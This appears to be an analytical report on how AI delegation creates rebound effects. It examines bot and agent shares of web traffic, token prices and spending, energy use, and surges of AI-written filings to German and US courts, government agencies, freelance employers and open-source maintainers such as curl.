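The two percentages have different denominators. One covers only requests "to HTML content", meaning the documents that hold web pages' text and layout, according to the Cloudflare chart label quoted by Affiverse, a marketing site. The other also covers requests for images, scripts and the data that apps exchange with servers. Cloudflare confirms the distinction in its own publications. Cloudflare (2025) warned that its HTML shares would differ from the dashboard's shares for all content. *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026) reports that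 in early 2026 bots made 30.5% of all requests but more than half of those for HTML pages.

The gap arises largely because people's devices make more requests for each page. A browser loads the page and then its images and scripts, whereas the AI services that Chen and colleagues tested never requested the script file used by the test page. The two June figures are consistent if people's devices make about 2.5 times as many requests per page as bots do. The HTML figure is therefore the better guide to how often pages are opened, while the other figure better reflects the traffic the network carries. Prince mistakenly presented the HTML figure as a fact about all online traffic.

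His "first time" claim is also doubtful. PPC Land, citing Cloudflare's data, reports that people made 43.5% of page requests in 2025, which leaves about 56.5% for bots. If Cloudflare defined bots the same way in both years, bots already made most page requests in 2025, and the June 2026 figure is only one percentage point higher.

| Measure | Period | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, requests for web pages | 2025 average | about 56.5% |
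| Cloudflare, requests for web pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare, all requests | July–September 2025 | 30.1% |
| Cloudflare, all requests | July–September 2026 | 35.5% |
| Imperva, all requests to its customers | 2024 | 51% |
| Imperva, all requests to its customers | 2025 | over 53% |

Imperva, a security firm owned by Thales, finds that bots make up more than half of traffic, even though it counts every kind of request. TechnologyChecker attributes this to Imperva's customers, who buy protection for login pages, checkouts and data services, where bots concentrate. *terms.txt* (2026) notes that the Imperva and Cloudflare figures aren't comparable and that neither counts agents separately.

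### Crawlers, agents and attackers

Automated traffic comes from several sources. Training crawlers copy pages in bulk to train AI models. Search crawlers build search engines' indexes. Agents and assistants open pages in response to users' requests. Attackers try stolen passwords or copy a site's content against the owner's wishes.

TechnologyChecker gives Cloudflare's breakdown of AI crawling by purpose for July to September 2026. Training made up 47.6%, search 8.3% and requests made for a user 3.7%. Another 38.9% came from crawlers with mixed purposes, such as Google's, which gathers pages for both search and AI.

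Cloudflare found that requests made for users rose more than 21-fold between January and early December 2025, though from a low level. At the peak of training activity, there were still 32 training requests for every request made for a user.

HUMAN Security's best-known figure is that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, or almost 80-fold. The company itself says that the growth started "from a very low base". By December 2025, agents still made up only 1.7% of the AI traffic it observed. Its other percentages show where the growth in AI traffic that year came from, with January's total set to 100:

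| | January 2025 | December 2025 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 90 | 212 | 65% |
| Scrapers collecting current information | 10 | 69 | 31% |
| Agents and agentic browsers | close to 0 | 5 | 3% |
| All AI traffic | 100 | 287 | |

The category that grew 80-fold thus contributed about a thirtieth of the increase. More recent growth is slower but still rapid. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that the security firm DataDome saw agent traffic rise 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would quadruple in a year.

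However, HUMAN counts as "agents" only those that click through sites, fill in forms or buy things. When someone asks ChatGPT a question and it looks up a page, the request comes from a program called ChatGPT-User, which produced 32% of AI traffic in HUMAN's data in 2025. Delegation that includes these lookups is therefore much larger than the 1.7%. It is also much larger than Cloudflare's 3.7%, perhaps because HUMAN's AI traffic goes almost entirely to shops, media and travel sites, where people have a lot to look up.

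Even at the higher figure, delegation isn't the reason bots make most page requests. According to Cloudflare, AI bots other than Google's made 4.2% of page requests in 2025. If a third of those were for users, delegation accounted for about 1.4% of page requests, while bots of all kinds led people by 13 percentage points. AI traffic has grown since then, but most of that lead came from older kinds of automation. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) is misleading on this point, because it says "agent traffic" crossed a historic threshold and then gives the share of all traffic that isn't human.

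HUMAN estimates that nearly one in five visits to a typical customer's site in 2025 was a scraping attempt, almost double the 2022 rate. Its customers pay for protection from such attacks, so the rate for ordinary sites could be lower. These attackers are also hard to tell from agents, since a program that rapidly checks a shop's prices could be working for a shopper or a competitor.

### How far to trust the counts

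Cloudflare, HUMAN, Imperva and DataDome all sell tools for managing bots, and Cloudflare also helps sites charge for crawling, so they have a commercial reason to publicise alarming numbers. This affects which numbers reach the headlines, but it doesn't make the counts wrong, and Prince's critic found the lower figure on Cloudflare's own dashboard.

Classification is a more basic problem. Cloudflare scores each request from 1 to 99 and counts those below 30 as bot traffic. On 24 September 2026 the bot share of all requests jumped by about two percentage points, on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed its classification, since bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to have changed their behaviour together.

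Traffic logs understate the agents' share, partly because some agents don't identify themselves. xAI's requests look as if they come from an ordinary browser on a Mac, and only 38 of the 100 that Chen and colleagues checked came from hosting companies. Osmonbekov (2026) adds in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that agentic browsers that imitate people routinely get past filters. Agents can also bypass web pages and request data directly. She reports that agents already issue 70% of the commands that access data through the payment company Stripe's interface.

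Double counting can instead make agent traffic look larger than it is. On Glasp, about half the requests labeled ChatGPT-User failed Cloudflare's identity check. They matched the verified requests almost one for one, so Watanabe and Nakayashiki think each pair is probably a single fetch logged twice. If so, a site owner who counted every request with that label would get about twice the true number.

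Logs from organisations that don't sell bot protection confirm that automated traffic is heavy, but its share varies widely between sites. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and its sister projects, attributes 35% of their page views to bots. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) attributes 80–95% of the traffic to a small organisation's site over 20 days to AI bots. The organisation, the Community Science Institute, publishes water-quality data for New York State. The estimate is based on how regular the requests were and how many came from outside the region, so some of the traffic may have come from bots unrelated to AI.

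### Server load and lost visits

The bots slowed the Institute's site for its human visitors. Wikimedia can absorb far more traffic, but it pays for the capacity. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes a sharp rise in demand since the start of 2024, especially for Wikimedia's 144 million images, videos and other files. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (Petrillo and Müller) reports a 50% increase in bandwidth since January 2024 and attributes most of it to bots.

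Bots make 35% of Wikimedia's page views but account for 65% of its most expensive traffic. If the two percentages cover the same requests, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely to be expensive as a person's. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in caching centres around the world, which handle most human requests cheaply. Crawlers request everything, including pages that hardly anyone reads, which have to come from the main data centres at greater expense.

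Crawlers cause most of this load, but agents may burden sites in the same way. On Glasp, neither Google nor Bing had crawled 58% of the pages that ChatGPT-User opened in the previous four weeks. This suggests that people's questions often lead it to obscure pages, though most of Glasp's pages are obscure anyway.

Websites also lose visitors when people get their answers elsewhere. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* reports an 8% fall in Wikipedia's human page views between March and August 2025, compared with the same months of 2024. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but the Wikimedia Foundation worries that fewer readers will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, cites an outside estimate that visits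 fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025, though the article's writer doubts that AI summaries are the main reason.

Commercial publishers earn less from advertising when fewer people visit their sites. Weiss and colleagues say that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of site. At constant advertising rates, a site that lost 40% of its human traffic would earn about 40% less from adverts while still paying to serve the bots. But the 40% figure is the worst case and comes from a company that sells publishers a remedy. It also doesn't show that AI caused the fall. Weiss and colleagues give no figure for lost revenue, though they doubt that licensing deals with AI companies will fully replace it.

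Publishers often complain about how many pages AI companies read for each visitor they send back. TechnologyChecker put the number for the third quarter of 2026 at 1,083 for Perplexity, 988 for Anthropic, 309 for OpenAI and about 5 for Google. These ratios mostly reflect bulk crawling. On Glasp, ChatGPT-User opened only 1.24 pages for each visitor that ChatGPT sent. Glasp is only one site, and many of those visitors went to pages that ChatGPT-User hadn't opened during the study. Still, the difference between 309 and 1.24 suggests that delegated lookups bring publishers far more visitors per page read than training does.

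### How much of this is a rebound

Crawling for training isn't a rebound from delegation, since no user handed over a task. Companies do it to build their products, and it would continue even if users asked no more questions than before. The largest identified part of AI traffic and much of the cost to Wikimedia are therefore not rebound effects.

Lookups for users are delegated tasks, and an assistant can be expected to make fewer requests than the user would have. Suppose a person would have opened four pages to answer a question, and a browser makes 2.5 requests per page where a bot makes one. The person causes ten requests, while an assistant that opens the same four pages causes four, a saving of 60%. If the assistant opens seven pages, half the saving is gone and the rebound is 50%. Above ten pages, it causes more requests than the person would have, which is backfire. An assistant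 that fetched each page six times, as xAI's typically does, would reach backfire on its second page. These figures only count requests, and a few requests for obscure pages can use more of a site's resources than many for popular ones.

Publishers can lose human visits even without a rebound in requests. If an assistant opens exactly the pages its user would have opened, the number of requests stays the same, but nobody sees the adverts.

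The logs can't show how many of the lookups are induced demand. Requests made for users grew 21-fold in 2025, partly because more people started using assistants and companies added web search to them. Some replaced visits people would have made themselves, and others answered questions nobody would have bothered to look up. HUMAN found that human traffic on its customers' sites still grew by 3.1% in 2025, so assistants didn't cause browsing there to fall overall, but it might have grown faster without them.

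Researchers could find out by adapting the chauffeur experiments. They could give some people an assistant for a few weeks, record every page each person and their assistant requested, and compare the totals with those from the weeks before and those of people who had no assistant.

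## Spending and energy data on agents' computing

Everything an agent reads or writes is billed by the token. *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) reports that token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while an index of spending on language models roughly doubled in the half-year to June 2026. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calls this "Jevons paradox in action". He says companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and generating more code, and end up with higher bills. Fortune repeated the claim in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026).

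### A price index read as a spending total

Slok's evidence is the Silicon Data LLM Token Expenditure Index, which he describes as tracking total spending. Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, describes it as a daily average of the price buyers pay per million tokens. The index covers more than 400 models and gives more weight to those on which buyers spend more. *Elastic Expectations*, Flight's (2026) analysis for the trading firm Citadel Securities, also uses the index as a measure of price. If Salas and Flight are right, the average price doubled, and Slok's figures don't show what happened to total spending.

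An average price weighted by spending can rise even while spending falls. Suppose companies spend $100 on a model that costs $1 per million tokens and $100 on one that costs $10. The average is $5.50. If they drop the cheaper model, their spending halves but the average rises to $10.

Both parts of the headline can be true without a Jevons paradox, because tokens of a given quality became cheaper while buyers moved to better models that cost more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price paid per token stayed roughly flat during 2025.

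Other figures do show rapid growth in spending. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that companies' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Rogelberg reports that, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain, the cost of tokens halved during 2025 while the number used grew by 450%. That is 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price, so spending rose about 2.75-fold.

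The pattern in 2026 is less steady. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September, according to Ramp, a corporate payments company. In July, spending per employee rose by 49% among the 1% of firms that spend most, according to Flight. Flight takes this as tentative evidence that demand responds strongly to price. In August the same group cut its spending by nearly 10%, but over the two months spending still rose by about a third. Some firms may have spent more because the models were better, since OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July.

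### Other reasons for growing bills

Companies' total spending is the product of four things:

spending = firms × tasks per firm × tokens per task × price per token

Token use can multiply while the number of tasks per firm hardly changes. As a hypothetical example, Bain's 5.5-fold growth in tokens could come from twice as many firms, each doing 10% more tasks with 2.5 times as many tokens per task. Bain's analysts mention two causes that don't depend on lower prices. Firms upgrade to newer models instead of keeping the savings, and agents use more tokens per query as they take on more complex work.

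Management fashion also contributed to the spending. In early 2026 some companies encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible, and displayed employees' token use on leaderboards. Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards in May. Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month.

Falling prices may still explain part of the growth in the number of firms using AI and in tokens per task. A firm may adopt AI because it has become affordable, and an agent that checks its work five times is worth running only if tokens are cheap. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) calls the combination of falling prices and growing use "consistent with a Jevons-like rebound". That is fair, but the same combination would appear if better models had attracted the extra use regardless of price.

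### How strongly demand responds to price

A price cut raises spending only if the price elasticity of demand is more negative than −1. Demirer and colleagues estimated this elasticity from OpenRouter's records, as did *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened when OpenAI temporarily discounted two models, Terra and Luna. For comparison, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for ordinary cloud computing.

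| Evidence | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models | −0.05 to −0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Sellers of the same model | −1.11 |
| OpenRouter, Terra at 60% off | One model before and during a discount | about −1.9 |
| OpenRouter, Luna at 90% off | One model before and during a discount | about −1.1 |
| Recent cloud studies | Rented computers | −0.5 to −0.94 |
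| Early cloud study, 2013 data | Rented computers | −1.2 |

The lowest estimate is from *State of AI*, which found, according to BestHub's summary, that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This estimate is probably too low, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, which hides the effect of price.

Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell the same open-source model at different prices. Their estimate of −1.11 has a margin of error from about −0.7 to −1.5, so the true figure could be on either side of −1. Customers who switch to a cheaper seller also raise that seller's sales without raising total sales, so the response of the whole market must be weaker than the estimate. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run.

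After the discounts began, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, so customers spent more on both models despite the lower prices. But the models were less than three weeks old, and their use might have grown quickly anyway. Customers may also have switched from other models or, because part of the discount applied only on OpenRouter, from buying directly from OpenAI. When that part ended in mid-August, the price doubled, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount, which suggests that something other than price drove much of the growth.

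One set of OpenRouter's data covered only about 2% of global AI use, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026). OpenRouter's customers are also mostly app developers and young companies, who may watch prices more closely than large firms do.

None of these estimates shows that total demand for tokens has an elasticity beyond −1. But they all measure responses over days or months, and Demirer and colleagues leave open whether the response is larger over several years. Companies need time to find uses for a cheaper technology. Households first bought electricity mainly for lighting, and many of its other uses took decades to appear.

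### Price cuts and energy savings

An elasticity beyond −1 means people spend more when the price falls, but energy use can rise even when the elasticity is much closer to zero. The two thresholds are the same only if the price and the energy per token fall by the same percentage.

OpenAI cut Luna's list price by about 80% in July 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The company credited greater efficiency, though Axios also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes improvements that lowered the cost of serving the model by 20% and others that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together these would reduce the cost by about 30%.

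If the energy per token also fell by 30%, customers would have to use five times as many tokens before their spending on Luna rose, but only 43% more before its energy use rose. An elasticity of about −0.22 would be enough to produce that 43% increase, and most of the estimates above are stronger. Competition that lowers prices without saving energy therefore increases the chance of backfire, a rise in total energy use. However, customers who switch to Luna from a larger model probably use less energy per token, so token counts are only a rough guide to energy use.

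### The energy for a chat reply and an agent's task

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy needed to run a model at 0.0005 watt-hours (Wh) per token. At that rate, a 500-token chat reply takes 0.25 Wh. The website Mentat claims that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, but it offers no measurements, so the range is only an assumption here. Applied to the 500-token reply, it implies 1.25 to 7.5 Wh per agent task.

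Suppose someone who used to ask a chatbot ten questions a day starts giving an agent ten tasks a day, then thirty because delegating is easy.

| | Energy a day, at 5 times the tokens | Energy a day, at 30 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 chat replies | 2.5 Wh | 2.5 Wh |
| 10 agent tasks | 12.5 Wh | 75 Wh |
| 30 agent tasks | 37.5 Wh | 225 Wh |
| 30 agent tasks, with 90% less energy per token | 3.75 Wh | 22.5 Wh |

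Even a 90% cut in energy per token doesn't bring this person back to 2.5 Wh. With that cut, if each task takes 5 times as many tokens as before, energy use exceeds its old level once the number of tasks more than doubles. If each task takes 30 times as many, energy use triples even with the same number of tasks.

The example probably overstates the agent's energy use. An agent rereads its instructions and earlier steps many times, and Demirer and colleagues explain that providers charge very little for text they have already processed because they can skip the computation. However, large models use more energy per token than small ones, which a single average does not show.

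If an agent does something its user would otherwise have done by hand, its energy use should be compared with that of the manual work, not a chat reply. An hour's work on a 50-watt laptop takes 50 Wh, so an agent that does the job with 7.5 Wh could save energy if the laptop stays off and the user doesn't spend the freed hour on something energy-intensive, such as driving.

### A model of energy use outside data centres

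Offices, factories and freight companies use far more energy than data centres, and AI may change how much they use. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* estimates these changes for the United States. It starts from each sector's energy use and the share of its workers' tasks that AI could speed up, which together give the energy "exposed" to AI. It then calculates

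net change = exposed energy × [(1 − η) × (1 + ε) − 1]

where η is the fraction of energy saved per unit of activity and ε is the growth in activity.

The table gives the results in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, assuming that every sector adopts AI fully. The two percentage columns follow from the medians of the model's assumed ranges.

| Sector | Exposed energy | Saving per unit of activity | Extra activity | Net change |
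|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 1,230 TWh | 15% | 12% | −64 TWh |
| Industry | 1,320 TWh | 17% | 55% | +366 TWh |
| Commercial transport | 1,000 TWh | 21% | 67% | +328 TWh |

The median total increase is about 630 TWh, with a range of 150 to 1,200 TWh. American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023. The totals include petrol, gas and other fuels as well as electricity, but leave out wholly new activities that AI might make possible.

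The difference between the sectors comes mostly from an assumption about demand. The model multiplies a basic rebound by 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings, where demand soon levels off, and by 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport. A sector's energy use rises once the multiplier exceeds about 0.8, which lies between the two ranges. Energy use in industry and transport therefore rises in more than 99% of the model's 10,000 random draws mainly because of the ranges the researchers chose. They say that these percentages aren't empirical probabilities and that no AI-specific rebound estimates exist for these sectors.

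The basic rebound is doubtful too. For tasks that AI takes over completely, the model's central assumption is 55%, a figure from Saunders's study of manufacturing. A 55% rebound means that 45% of the expected saving remains, but the model uses the figure as a 55% increase in activity. It then roughly doubles that increase for industry because demand for manufactured goods is elastic, a response that Saunders's figure may already include.

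The paper reports that converting the rebound percentages properly halves the total increase in energy use and does not change whether each sector's use rises or falls. But applying the paper's conversion formula to the median assumptions gives a net saving of about 60 TWh, so whether total use rises or falls may depend on how the conversion is done.

Commercial buildings account for more than four-fifths of the energy now exposed to actual AI use. If the model's results per unit of exposed energy hold at this early stage, the savings in those buildings almost exactly cancel the increases in industry and transport. The large increase in the forecast would therefore come from factories and freight companies that have barely begun to use AI.

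### Costs to other people

Data centres pass the cost of their electricity on to customers, so the price of tokens already includes it. But electricity is a small part of that price. At 0.0005 Wh per token, a million tokens use half a kilowatt-hour, which costs 5 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about 7% of the 68 cents per million tokens that Ramp's customers were paying in September.

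*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites International Energy Agency forecasts that data centres' electricity use will rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to around 1,000 TWh in 2030. Gas and coal are expected to supply about half of that electricity in the near term, and the resulting emissions, which are underpriced, could reach about 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, and nobody knows exactly how much of the electricity goes to AI, let alone to agents.

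Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* that carbon prices have been too low to change how companies use AI. They also doubt that companies will limit prompts voluntarily.

Even a high carbon price might not reduce the number of tasks much. On a grid that emits 429 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the figure Rottenberg and colleagues give for training GPT-3, a million tokens cause about 0.2 kilograms of emissions. A charge of $100 a tonne would add 2 cents to the 68-cent price, or 3%. At an elasticity of −0.5, customers would use only about 1.5% fewer tokens. The charge could still cut emissions by making cleaner electricity more attractive to data centres.

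Data centres strain local grids much more than the world average suggests. According to Rottenberg and colleagues, one large data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and almost half of American data-centre capacity is in five regions. Data centres use about 20% of Ireland's electricity. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* mentions an Irish moratorium on connecting new data centres to the grid, and record prices in the auctions where PJM, a large American grid operator, secures future generating capacity.

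These auctions put a price on scarce capacity that other electricity users also pay, so when data centres push the price up, households can face higher bills even if they never use an agent. Part of the increase is a transfer from households to power companies, so unlike pollution, it isn't entirely a loss to society. How much each household pays depends on how regulators divide the cost of new power stations and lines.

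## Case records: requests to courts, agencies, employers and maintainers

A court usually needs more judges to handle extra demand, whereas a data centre can add computers. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* looks for signs that AI is already overloading public offices. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains the service receiving them. The definition is broad because it counts ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

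### 84 cases from 2,288 candidates

The researchers chose 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts and tax. For each combination, they had a language model search the web for services that AI users might be flooding. This produced 2,288 candidates. Language models then gathered evidence on nearly all of them, and a researcher made the final decision on each. A case had to meet three criteria:

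- There was a specific, plausible way for AI to make the request easier.
- Official statements or another good source showed that requests had changed in a matching way.
- A government body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 countries met all the criteria, and the third criterion excluded more cases than any other. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

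In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents that navigate government websites on their own. So these cases mostly show the effects of delegating the writing, which is often the hardest part.

Services received more requests in 60% of the cases and longer or more complex ones in 90%. Half the cases involved both, so 34 of the 84 services received longer or more complex requests but not more of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes a reviewer's load as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. An office that counts only submissions would have missed the problem in those 34 cases.

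The researchers don't claim that AI caused any of the surges. Demand for public services also depends on the economy and policy changes. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The cases also can't show how common flooding is, because the researchers looked only for services that might be affected.

The paper argues that any other explanation would require many agencies to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news about AI, and the researchers accepted only cases that somebody had blamed on AI, so the agencies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The method could also miss many cases, because officials can often recognise a letter written by AI but would probably not notice an agent that had filled in a form correctly.

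### German social courts

The paper reports that some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI. These courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, and benefit claimants pay no court fee. According to NRV (2026), an association of judges, the 55% refers only to urgent proceedings in North Rhine-Westphalia, in which a court quickly decides whether someone should receive money before the main case ends. New ordinary suits in the state rose only 9% from 2024 to 2025, to 66,308, which was 26% fewer than in 2018, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

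Urgent proceedings have also grown fastest across the country. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that job centres, the offices that pay basic income support, received 31% more objections in January to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Suits against them rose by about 19% and urgent proceedings by 125%. Urgent proceedings increased in all 16 states and more than doubled in 12.

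The courts disagree about why caseloads rose. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025*, the court's president largely attributes the jump in urgent proceedings to AI. Hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit (2026), which reports almost 20% more cases in Hesse in 2025, points to the weak economy and rising living costs. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) names AI, changes in benefit law and the economy. The Gelsenkirchen court bases its estimates of AI use on its judges' experience, because nobody has to declare that AI wrote a filing.

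Hardship could explain why urgent proceedings grew faster than ordinary suits, because people start them when they are about to run out of money, but it doesn't explain the length of the filings. Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) mentions complaints of up to 300 pages in Saxony, and the flooding paper mentions letters of more than 4,000 pages. NRV says that AI-written filings are often only partly relevant and sometimes contain invented material, which judges still have to check carefully. AI has therefore very probably increased the work per case, but its share of the increase in cases is unknown.

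*Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026) reports that the president of the Federal Social Court has warned that urgent proceedings could block the courts. That hadn't happened by the end of 2025. In Duisburg, the backlog grew by only 4.4% and the average case took less time than before. Across North Rhine-Westphalia, the backlog of ordinary suits also grew by about 4%, mainly because the courts finished 3,274 fewer than in 2024. Urgent proceedings may have left judges less time for ordinary suits.

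### Suing without a lawyer in US federal courts

US federal courts have much better records. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about 20 years, roughly 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share reached 16.8%. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490.

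Almost all the increase came from plaintiffs without lawyers, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is setting out the facts clearly. There was almost no increase in patent and securities cases. Cases with lawyers didn't become less common, so most of the new plaintiffs probably wouldn't otherwise have sued. They sued despite a $405 filing fee, which AI doesn't reduce.

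Each case also involves more paperwork. By mid-2025, cases without lawyers produced 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. A docket entry records a step such as a motion, response or order. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases per court rose by about 87%. Entries also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, who can use AI too. Courts still finish cases as quickly as before, but Congress fixes the number of judges, and current guidance forbids judges from drafting opinions with AI.

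Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no group without it to compare. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the paper neglects other causes:

- Filings had been rising since 2021, before ChatGPT.
- Households were falling behind on their debts, and people who can't pay a credit card bill can't afford a lawyer.
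- In 2025 the federal government cut back its own enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left people to sue for themselves.

Debt explains little of the pattern. People who fall behind on debts usually appear in court as defendants, yet the number of defendants without lawyers fell. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose filing fee was waived because of low income dropped from 42.3% to 35.9%. Given the rise in filings, this means that cases with a waiver grew by roughly 31% and cases without one by 72%.

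The cut in enforcement is a more plausible cause, because it affected the kinds of case in which filings rose. It may well explain part of the larger jump in the number of cases in 2025, but it can't explain the earlier increase from 11.4% of cases in fiscal 2023 to 14.5% in 2024.

The complaints themselves also contain evidence of AI use. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that such detectors often make mistakes and that the benchmark cited for this one didn't include legal writing. However, the 800 older complaints are legal writing, and the detector raised almost no false alarms on them. It may miss text that people have edited, so the true share could be higher. The sample also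 includes complaints by lawyers, so it doesn't show how many self-represented plaintiffs use AI.

### Which services are most exposed

Two features stand out in the flooding paper's more serious cases, which include court claims and objections to tax valuations. First, each request matters, because it could bring the sender money or because the law obliges an office to deal with it. Second, the service had no real limit on requests and relied on the difficulty of making one to keep numbers down. The theory of effort as a screen predicts trouble for services like these. Tax returns have both features too, although a rule of one return per person each year limits how many more can arrive.

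The paper suggests that governments assess how likely each service is to be flooded with requests and how much harm that would do. A service that takes in structured data can process many simple cases automatically, so it can cope with a surge better than one that accepts letters of any length. Flooding does more harm where the budget relies on many eligible people not applying. For example, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past.

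According to the paper, the strain has been moderate so far. Staff are overworked and agencies have asked for more money, but earlier campaigns of mass comments on proposed rules caused more trouble. The paper predicts that governments could stop most flooding if they had to, though often by making services harder for everyone to use.

### How governments have responded

Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, often with nothing more than guidance on using AI. The main practical measures were:

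| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for staff | 21 (25%) | Brazil improved its detection of AI-generated medical certificates in claims for disability benefit |
| Added friction | 14 (17%) | Japan blocked some internet addresses from commenting on a plan |
| Small redesigns | 13 (15%) | South Korea introduced a service that checks whether case numbers are genuine |

AI tools usually handle a single step, such as sorting public comments by sentiment. None of the redesigns was a major reform, which can take years. Adding friction is quicker, because an agency that already has a payment system can raise its fee. The researchers didn't measure how well any of the responses worked.

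Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. The flooding paper records this as a rise in the number of requests, not in their complexity. Opposition politicians called the changes undemocratic. The government's claim that AI caused the wave deserves more suspicion than a similar claim from a court, because the requests often seek documents that a government would prefer not to release. A fee would also deter journalists and citizens who write their own requests.

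Germany may soon charge as well. Schebitz (2026), in *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*, reports that the state justice ministers are examining whether people should contribute to the cost of AI-written urgent applications. taz (2026) describes a possible "protective fee". The ministers' resolutions aren't binding, and it's unclear how a court would decide who has to pay, since nobody has to disclose using AI. NRV proposes a digital service that would help people prepare their applications, which could make them shorter and more relevant without deterring anyone.

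### Employers, maintainers and publishers

Job applications show how extra requests can harm other senders as well as the receiver. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short projects with a written proposal, and used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before tools such as ChatGPT existed, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who had tailored their proposals, but afterwards they weren't, because a tailored proposal no longer showed much about the worker.

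Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before ChatGPT, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The effect would be smaller if proposals still carried some information. The results suggest that strong applicants lose work when everyone can produce a good letter, whether or not they use AI themselves.

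Open-source software projects often depend on a few volunteers, called maintainers, to review what strangers send them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports were worthless AI output. Only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability, a much lower share than in earlier years. Curl stopped paying rewards for such reports at the end of January 2026. That same month, the drawing-software company tldraw, which had similar trouble with code contributions, said it would automatically close those from outsiders.

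AI can also produce good reports. In September 2025 Stenberg praised a researcher whose AI-assisted list of problems led to about 50 fixes in curl. The researcher had selected and checked what he sent, work that careless senders leave to the maintainer. Better models should make more of the unchecked reports correct, but Naito points out that this doesn't remove the load, because somebody still has to fix the problem each correct report identifies.

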